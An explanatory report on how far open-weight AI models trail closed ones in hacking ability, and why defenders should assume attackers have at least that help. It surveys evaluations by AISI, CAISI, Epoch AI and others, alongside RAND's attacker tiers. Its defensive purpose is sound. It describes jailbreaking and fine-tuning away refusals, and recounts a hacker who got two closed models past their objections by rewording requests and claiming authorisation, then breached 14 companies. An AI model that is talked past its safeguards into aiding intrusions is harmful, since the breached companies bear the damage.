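# Open-weight AI models as the minimum hacking capability to assume of attackers

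## Open-weight models, closed models and the people who attack with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat page or a paid connection for programmers. The best open-weight models of 2026 can find software flaws, write code that exploits them and carry out parts of a break-in. Their hacking ability matches that of closed models released roughly four to seven months earlier. Some people conclude that the companies building the most advanced AI should plan their own defences on the assumption that every capable attacker has help at least this good. Some writers call this assumed minimum a floor. A capable attacker here means a person or group with enough skill, money and computing power to run an open-weight model and act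 on its output.

### Weights and who controls them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns text into more text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that function. During training, a computer runs the function on huge amounts of text, code and exercises, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights are saved as a file. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) puts one Chinese open-weight model at three trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about three terabytes. A disk of that size is cheap, and although the processors that can run such a model at a useful speed are expensive, anyone can rent them by the hour.

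There are few other obstacles to running an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3*, another Chinese model, is available on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Its page gives one command to install free server software and another to start the model. The user can then ask it anything without being observed, and can train it further on any data (fine-tuning).

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. As Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, this lets the developer update safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off an account or shut the whole service down. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body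 that tests AI models, stresses that releasing the weights gives up this control permanently, because people can copy them, pass them on and run them on private machines beyond any monitoring. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A downloaded model keeps refusing until its user trains the refusals away, which is often easy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open-weight in about two weeks. Its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, offered the model through its website and API in late October 2026 and promised on the Kimi blog to release the full weights by November 4. Until it released them, Moonshot could have banned users or withdrawn the model. The weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) was published.

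A developer therefore has to take any measures against misuse of an open-weight model before releasing it. Moonshot says it cut the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, and criminals would ignore a licence anyway.

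Open-weight models also have uses unrelated to attacks. AISI notes that users can host them privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt them to special tasks, rely on a model that no provider can change or retire, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. One company may release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, best known for closed models, published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

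Five families of models recur in the evidence on hacking:

- GLM, open-weight, from Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu: GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GLM-5.3 (launched in August 2026, weights on August 28).
- Kimi, open-weight, from Moonshot AI: K2.5 (January 2026), K3 (July 2026) and K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in early November).
- DeepSeek, open-weight, from the Chinese company of the same name: V3.2-Speciale (December 2025) and V4-Pro (about April 2026).
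- Claude, closed, from the American company Anthropic: Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Mythos Preview (April 2026), which Anthropic kept from the general public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was out by late August 2026 and Opus 5.5 by late October.
- GPT, closed, from the American company OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was out by late August 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by late October.

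The frontier, at any date, is the best capability among released models. Developers also hold unreleased models, which may be stronger.

### An intrusion in outline

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a crime syndicate with about ten members and $1 million. The syndicate rents ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and specialises in breaking in through web applications and devices that face the public internet. It owns the servers and tools for an attack but does not yet have access to the company it wants to extort.

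The group starts by looking for a flaw in something the company exposes, such as the gateway staff use to log in from home. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the software's maintainers don't know about and so have had zero days to fix. Or it may be an n-day, which somebody has already published or patched. N-days stay useful because many organisations are slow to install updates, and because anyone who reads a patch closely can see where the mistake was. An AI model can help with either kind by reading through a program's code for mistakes or by working out what changed between the old and patched versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on its *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

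Before an attacker can use a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes the system do what the attacker wants through that flaw. Many flaws will crash a program when it receives the wrong input, and turning that crash into control of the program takes trial and error. A model can write a version of the exploit, run it, read the error and try again for as long as someone pays for the computing.

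The exploit gives the group access to one machine. The group could also skip the first two steps and get in with a stolen password or a convincing email, which a model can draft. Security experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, or use social engineering (tricking staff).

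The first machine the group breaks into seldom holds what the group wants, so the group maps the network, collects passwords, gains administrator rights and moves from one machine to the next. It often uses the company's own administration tools, which look less suspicious than outside software, a practice called living off the land. A model can interpret the output of each command, suggest the next one and keep track of what the group has already tried. AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts an attack from start to finish.

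Last, the group finds the valuable files, copies them out without setting off alarms, and makes its demand. Here a model can sort through thousands of documents to find the few worth stealing.

Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain, a term from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, lists the techniques attackers have used at each stage. Both rest on observed behaviour, as Zhang notes, so they are more useful for describing what attackers have done than for judging what a given attacker could do with a new tool.

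### What an AI developer has to protect

Threat modelling means deciding whom to defend against and what they can do. It starts with what the defender has that somebody might want. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the strongest states, lists the most capable models; the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones; the data going into the models, which an enemy could poison; and their output, which an enemy could use to learn to imitate them. Some of these models are internal, used by the developer's own staff and not on sale. A developer with paying users also holds customer data, from account details to private conversations.

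The weights matter most because they are the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Building a frontier model takes processors, data and know-how on a vast scale, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the mathematical structure that the weights fill in. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

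The thief also gets the model without its access controls, which are the developer's limits on who may use it and for what. Monitoring, filters and bans operate on the developer's servers, so the thief can use a stolen closed model like an open-weight one. If the developer had not yet released the model, it may be stronger than any on the market.

Algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better, could rival weights as a target for theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some of them strategically more valuable than any single model because they make it possible to build many. They are also harder to guard, since an idea may leak in a casual conversation, while weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few locked-down servers. A thief without the processors, data and engineers to use a stolen training method could sell it but would otherwise gain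 little from it. Weights are more useful to an attacker who wants help with hacking soon.

### RAND's tiers of attacker

A developer cannot defend every asset against everyone at an acceptable cost, so it must next decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Zhang complains that AI developers often leave this assumption unstated when they judge a model's risks, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and staying power. RAND combined similar factors into one scale of five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should protect against it.

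| Tier | People and time | Budget | Expertise | Infrastructure and access | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional experience in information security | None | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
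| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less of it but already have access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Experience across hacking, spying and physical operations | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
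| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of the public state of the art | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The tiers classify operations, so the same attackers can appear in more than one. A skilled hacker group works at OC2 when it spreads its attacks across thousands of targets and at OC3 when it spends months on a single victim. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. RAND put both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ.

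The security levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and prompt updates. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and pays outsiders to look for security holes, but these protections still rely on its own staff being honest. SL3 also guards against dishonest staff by letting fewer people touch the weights and requiring them to use software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the isolated machines that store the weights. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for a network with no outside connection, containing enclaves for the weights whose outbound links physically lack the bandwidth to carry off a model. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" the attackers they are matched to, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system.

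These are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and had experts rate 38 ways of stealing weights for each tier. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two tiers above. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would understate what states can do.

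RAND defines every tier by comparison with a team of people. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months, regardless of who or what does the work. Help from an AI model therefore does not change the definitions, but it can move an attacker up a tier.

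## The argument for assuming a minimum, premise by premise

An AI developer that plans with RAND's tiers has to decide how much AI help to grant each attacker. It cannot find out by watching, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines send the developer no requests. The argument for an assumed minimum starts instead from what anyone can download:

1. At any date, the best open-weight model hacks about as well as the frontier did L months earlier.
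2. Anyone can obtain that model, and nobody can undo its release.
3. Its users can remove its safeguards.
4. A capable attacker can turn it to use.

If all four premises hold, every capable attacker has at least the hacking help that frontier models provided L months ago, whatever the developers of closed models do.

### The formula

In symbols, the conclusion is

A(t) ≥ F(t − L)

Here A(t) is the best AI help with hacking that a capable attacker could use on date t. L is the lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. F is the frontier, so F(t − L) is the hacking ability of the best model released at least L months before t. If the lag is six months, a capable attacker on December 1, 2026 could use AI at least as good at hacking as the best model released by June 1.

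Let O(t) be the hacking ability of the best open-weight model at date t. The lag premise is that O(t) = F(t − L), give or take measurement error. The other premises give A(t) ≥ O(t), because an attacker who can get the model, switch off its refusals and act on its output has help at least as good as that model. Substituting F(t − L) for O(t) gives the formula, A(t) ≥ F(t − L).

The formula has no term for access controls on closed models. F counts Mythos Preview even though Anthropic did not release that model to the general public, and the formula covers attackers who have never had an account with a closed developer. Closed developers could still affect the minimum indirectly by doing something that makes open-weight developers catch up faster or slower, which would change L.

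However, a model's hacking ability varies with the kind of task, so each kind has its own F and its own L. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short tasks that each test one skill. On simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

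The lag also grows between releases, because the best open-weight model stays the same while closed models improve. A model that is four months behind at release is six months behind two months later, if nothing has replaced it. For the formula to hold on every date, L has to be the largest lag reached between releases rather than the lag on release day.

### What each premise assumes

The premise about the lag rests on tests of past models, and the next open-weight model may not fit the pattern. AISI warned in July 2026 that its measurements did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models had made that April. The tests are also easier than real attacks, since AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Open-weight and closed models face the same easy conditions, so this distorts the lag less than the scores. A lag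 of five months could be about right even if neither kind of model could break into a well-defended company.

The premise that nobody can recall published weights is much better supported. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, states it as firmly as AISI does. This premise implies that A(t) cannot fall, but A(t) will keep rising only if companies continue to publish weights. If they all stopped tomorrow, attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded, and L would grow by a month every month.

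The premise about safeguards covers a model's refusals, which users can overcome by fine-tuning or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model complies). Removing refusals gives users access to everything the model can do, but doesn't add to what it can do. Moonshot cut the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce what the model can do, so any success should lengthen the lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives little sign that it did. On three new ranges, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

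The last premise is nearly true by definition, since someone who can't run an open-weight model and act on its output doesn't count as a capable attacker. The dispute is over how many attackers qualify, especially among the amateurs and lone professionals in RAND's two lowest tiers. Most of them can afford to use such a model, as AISI estimated that one long attempt by GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network cost $46. Lack of skill probably excludes more of them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users, but concedes that attackers cannot yet ask such a model to run a whole campaign by itself.

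### A fact, a planning rule and the "near-frontier" claim

The formula is a factual claim about what attackers could use, and it leaves open what they do use. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is consistent with the formula, because attackers may be slow to take up new tools or may use them to replace methods that already worked.

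"Defend as if every capable attacker uses help this good" is a planning rule that can be sensible even if many attackers use no AI at all. Suppose one in five capable groups uses a good open-weight model, and ten capable groups independently attack the same company in a year. The chance that at least one of them uses such a model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A company attacked this often should plan for attackers with such a model. A small firm attacked by one capable group in a decade might spend more on following the rule than it would lose by ignoring it.

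Official security advice often takes this form. In *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, tells organisations to assume that they will be compromised. This is a planning assumption rather than a forecast that every organisation will be broken into. The agency wants them all to monitor their networks and have an incident response plan, because AI leaves them less time to patch and some attacks are hard to prevent.

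The cautious choice of L is also different for the fact and the rule. Because the frontier never goes down, a longer lag gives a lower minimum, and the claim that attackers meet it is more likely to be true. Someone who wants to be sure that claim is right should therefore choose a long lag. A defender has reason to choose a short one, because planning with a lag of seven months when the true figure is four underrates every attacker.

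Some people go further and call the help available to attackers "near-frontier", or in symbols, F(t − L) ≈ F(t). This does not follow from the four premises unless we also assume that the frontier changes little in L months.

The size of the difference depends on the speed of progress. One way to measure hacking ability is by time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, the frontier is ahead of the best open-weight model by a factor of 2^(L/D). Take a lag of six months and a frontier model that can complete 12-hour tasks:

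| Frontier's time horizon doubles every | Frontier's advantage | Longest task for the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | About 8.5 hours |
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 hours |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3 hours |

Although the lag is the same in every row, "near-frontier" fairly describes the top row but is misleading for the bottom one. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) states that open-weight models are only a few months behind, but that alone does not show how much weaker they are.

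*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on British government findings, gives scores on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. The best model released by March 2026 completed 9.8 steps on average, while the best model 18 months earlier completed fewer than two. Progress was uneven, but at a steady rate the gain would be about three steps every six months, so an attacker six months behind would have had a model that completed about seven.

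In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched the closed models of February on short tasks. The formula held for those tasks with a lag L of four months, but the help GLM-5.2 gave was not near-frontier, because the whole April jump had happened within those four months. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about level with a closed model from June.

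Another jump may have followed almost immediately. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on December 1, 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI has built, which contains no planted flaw. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed that range when AISI compared them.

### Why this is a minimum and not an estimate

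The formula gives a lower bound on A(t), not a best guess that is as likely to be too high as too low. An attacker who can use the best open-weight model may also have other help, which can only raise A(t).

Vincenzo Iozzo's phrase "floor, not the ceiling" applies here, and his tests of how well models find software flaws show one way attackers can exceed that minimum. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, he found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, returns the results of its actions and keeps it on task. An attacker with a better harness than the testers used would get better results from the same model. AISI did not try especially hard to maximize the performance of the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks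 its results slightly understate their capabilities.

Further training can also help. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, but it matched Opus throughout Iozzo's tests. He concluded that post-training, which a developer does after the base model is finished, mattered more than architecture. Attackers can also train the model themselves, and Saxe expects them to remove its safety training and teach it more about hacking. He thinks this can make it more useful to them than a closed model.

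Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good at hacking as its researchers could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes this training, which included practice on capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers also trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology. The retrained model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, so extra training by experts did not take gpt-oss to the frontier. However, a developer that tests only the version it publishes will miss any capability that such training adds.

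Attackers also misuse closed models. Uren recounts an investigation by the security firm OALABS Research into a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each objection by using milder wording. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the developers have teams that monitor and block them. That may be true of careful groups, but this hacker was careless and edited a résumé on a server used for the attacks. Anyone who can do the same with the newest closed model has help at the level of F(t), with no lag.

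Stealing the weights of an unreleased model could make an attacker even more capable. A state could also train its own model for hacking and keep it secret. AISI and Epoch AI cannot measure a model they don't know about, so the formula gives a developer very little information about the strongest attackers it faces. The developer needs a separate estimate for those attackers, based on intelligence and expert judgement.

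People with the same model will also achieve different results. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools, human expertise becomes "the differentiator above the new baseline". Saxe says that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. If so, the assumed minimum mainly changes what a defender expects from less skilled attackers.

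### The comparison with Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system apart from the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated this as "the enemy knows the system". An army cannot tell which of its code books and machines the enemy has copied, so it assumes the enemy has them all. Likewise, a developer that cannot tell which attackers run an open-weight model assumes that all capable attackers do. Once a design or a model is published, it does not become secret again.

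Unlike Kerckhoffs's principle, the assumed minimum doesn't identify what defenders should rely on. Kerckhoffs relied on the key, a short secret that its users can replace if it leaks, and cryptographers can calculate how much work it takes to guess a key of a given length. The assumed minimum describes only the attacker's tools, so the developer still has to find out which defences work against them. The weights that the developer is guarding can't serve as the key, because changing them after a theft doesn't affect the stolen copy.

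Kerckhoffs's assumption also never needs revising, because it already supposes that the enemy knows everything about the system, whereas the assumed minimum rises with each better open-weight model. Acting on the assumed minimum is also more expensive. A developer that assumes stronger attackers has to pay for stronger defences, while designing a cipher that can safely be public costs little extra, and outsiders may find its mistakes for free.

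### Who makes the assumption, and for whom

The UK's NCSC has moved towards the assumption over time. In its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, it judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into systems. By March 2026 it was telling defenders to assume that "at least some attackers already have access to capable AI tools", in a blog post by Paul J and Alan Steer quoted in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. AISI worked on the post with the NCSC, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents it as advice on how defenders can use AI to stay ahead.

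"At least some attackers" is weaker than "every capable attacker", and "capable AI tools" doesn't set a level that anyone could check against F(t − L). A company that many groups want to break into may still end up with much the same plan under the weaker wording, since it cannot know which of those groups have the tools. In the NCSC's post of December 1, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which is also for organisations in general, Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

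In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 22, 2026), the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warn that AI lowers barriers for attackers and that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. They urge leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. The statement is addressed to boards and executives across industry, "including vendors". AI companies are vendors, but the statement contains nothing specific to them, such as how to protect weights, and does not mention open-weight models.

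Uren nevertheless reads the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. He addresses his own argument to policymakers, who were debating whether to restrict models like Mythos when he wrote, four days after the statement. He considers that debate moot because free models are improving so quickly that keeping dangerous ones from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems, to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

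Part of that forecast soon came true. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 suggests that an open-weight model reached roughly this level within five months, although running a model of that size takes far more than a desktop computer. The forecast supports the view that restriction cannot work for ever, but it does not show that a delay of some months is useless. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar ability becomes available without safeguards.

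Iozzo also wrote for a policy debate over export controls, which began in industry and government after Anthropic announced Mythos. Saxe addresses AI developers more directly than the others do. He wants American companies to offer their best hacking capabilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, and to publish stronger open-weight models as well. He accepts that the open-weight models would help some attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for companies in democracies to run their systems on models under Chinese control. He does not discuss how the American companies should protect their weights from theft.

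## How many months open models trail in hacking ability

To set the assumed minimum, a defender needs an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag in hacking ability. In 2026 AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, Epoch AI and a team called Lyptus Research each estimated this lag, and their results range from about four to seven months. They tested different open-weight models on different tasks, and they also counted the months differently, which explains part of the spread.

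### From test scores to months

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives the same hacking tasks to an open-weight model and a series of closed models, finds the earliest closed model that did equally well, and counts the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. If it scores the same as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months. If it matches only Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, the lag is 204 days, or 6.7 months.

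A closed model used to measure the lag must have been at the frontier when it came out. Companies also release smaller, cheaper closed models, and an open-weight model that matches one released last month may still be half a year behind the frontier.

Closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model's score often falls between the scores of two closed models. The evaluator can measure the lag from the release of the stronger model, which was the first to reach the open-weight model's score, or from the release of the weaker one, which the open-weight model has overtaken. If the stronger model came out two months after the weaker one, measuring from its release makes the lag two months shorter.

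The evaluator also has to choose the date on which to measure the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example, though it measures general ability rather than hacking. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was level with a closed model that was 64 days old. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and that closed model was 93 days old. The 64-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, but a defender who wants to know what attackers could use on December 3 needs the 93-day figure.

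### AISI's short tasks

AISI's estimate of July 2026 rests mainly on 70 short tasks. They test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst
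- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in security
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI compared the average success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had both come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

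GLM-5.2 kept up with the two closed models at all four difficulty levels, so its average score was not due to the easy tasks. The evidence is weakest for the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that level's score.

In 2025, AISI tested open-weight models internally and found that those released between January and September were six to ten months behind. To keep old and new results comparable, it used only 70 of its current 96 tasks. The lag seems to have shrunk since then, but AISI based this conclusion on only two newer models. Its overall estimate is four to seven months, but the upper end comes from its simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

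### Putting different tests on one scale

AISI could compare success rates directly because all the models it tested did the same tasks. Comparing models across many tests is harder because few models have taken all of them. A model that solves 40 percent of a difficult set may be better than one that solves 70 percent of an easy set.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), borrows a solution from exam scoring. Item response theory estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time, from the record of who got what right. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the students are AI models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

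p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

Raising a model's ability by a fixed amount therefore multiplies its odds of success by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, as it does in chess ratings.

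A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the lead raises the odds from even to 10 to 1, a success rate of about 91 percent. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10 percent of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, and the success rate rises to about 53 percent. On an easy task, the same lead raises the rate only from 90 to about 99 percent. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a 50 percent success rate to 64 percent.

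CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking from four sets of tests. The two current ones are ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, and CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. The older two, Cybench and CVE-Bench, help place earlier models on the scale. GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months, which is the same as AISI found on its short tasks.

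CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. It solved 39 percent of the hardest CTF-Archive challenges, while Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent, Mythos Preview 66 percent and GPT-5.5 71 percent. GPT-5.5, which came out less than two months before GLM-5.2, had about 3.7 times its odds of success. If all the challenges were equally difficult, that would be a lead of roughly 230 points on CAISI's scale.

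CAISI's formula gives each model a single number for ability, so it assumes that a model that is better at one kind of hacking is better at all of them. If a model is good at puzzles and poor at writing exploits, its score will fall between the two and describe neither skill well.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the Cyber ECI, is also a single scale, but it draws largely on results published by others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen sources, including AISI's short tasks, two of AISI's simulated networks and OpenAI's tests of its own models. Most measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Epoch AI adjusts the scores where a test contains tasks that no model could complete. In ExploitGym, for example, a model must try to turn each of 898 real flaws into control of a program. Its makers think that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow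 this, so Epoch AI treats 65 percent as full marks.

By October 2026 the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores around it:

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
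| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.4, the best closed model of early March, but not the best closed models of April. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months counts from these closed models to mid-October, when it published the comparison. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, and counting to that date gives a lag of 4.7 months from Mythos Preview, the first of these closed models to reach GLM-5.3's score, or 5.8 months from GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's estimate looks longer than those of AISI and CAISI mainly because it counts to a later date.

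The agreement is weaker evidence because the three groups' estimates overlap. Epoch AI uses AISI's results as part of its index, and ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench appear in both Epoch AI's index and CAISI's. If one of these tests suits open-weight models, more than one estimate will understate the lag. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

### Lyptus Research and time horizons

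Lyptus Research measured time horizons at a 50 percent success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the study covered 291 tasks and found that open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026.

The best closed models in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, had time horizons of just over three hours. Lyptus Research found that the frontier's time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The open-weight model's lag was also 5.7 months, which put it one doubling behind. On that trend, it could handle tasks of about an hour and a half when closed models could handle three hours.

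### Estimates for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 in September. They describe Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and conclude that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview on April 7, less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. However, GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI.

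The newest estimate comes from comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which AISI considers representative of the frontier in June 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later, a lag of 4.9 months. This figure is based on three simulated networks rather than a large set of tasks.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed models | Lag in months, counted to the open release |
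|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | 291 tasks | Trend in time horizons | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four sets of tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen sets of tests | Between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview | 4.7 to 5.8 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | Mythos 5 | 4.9 |

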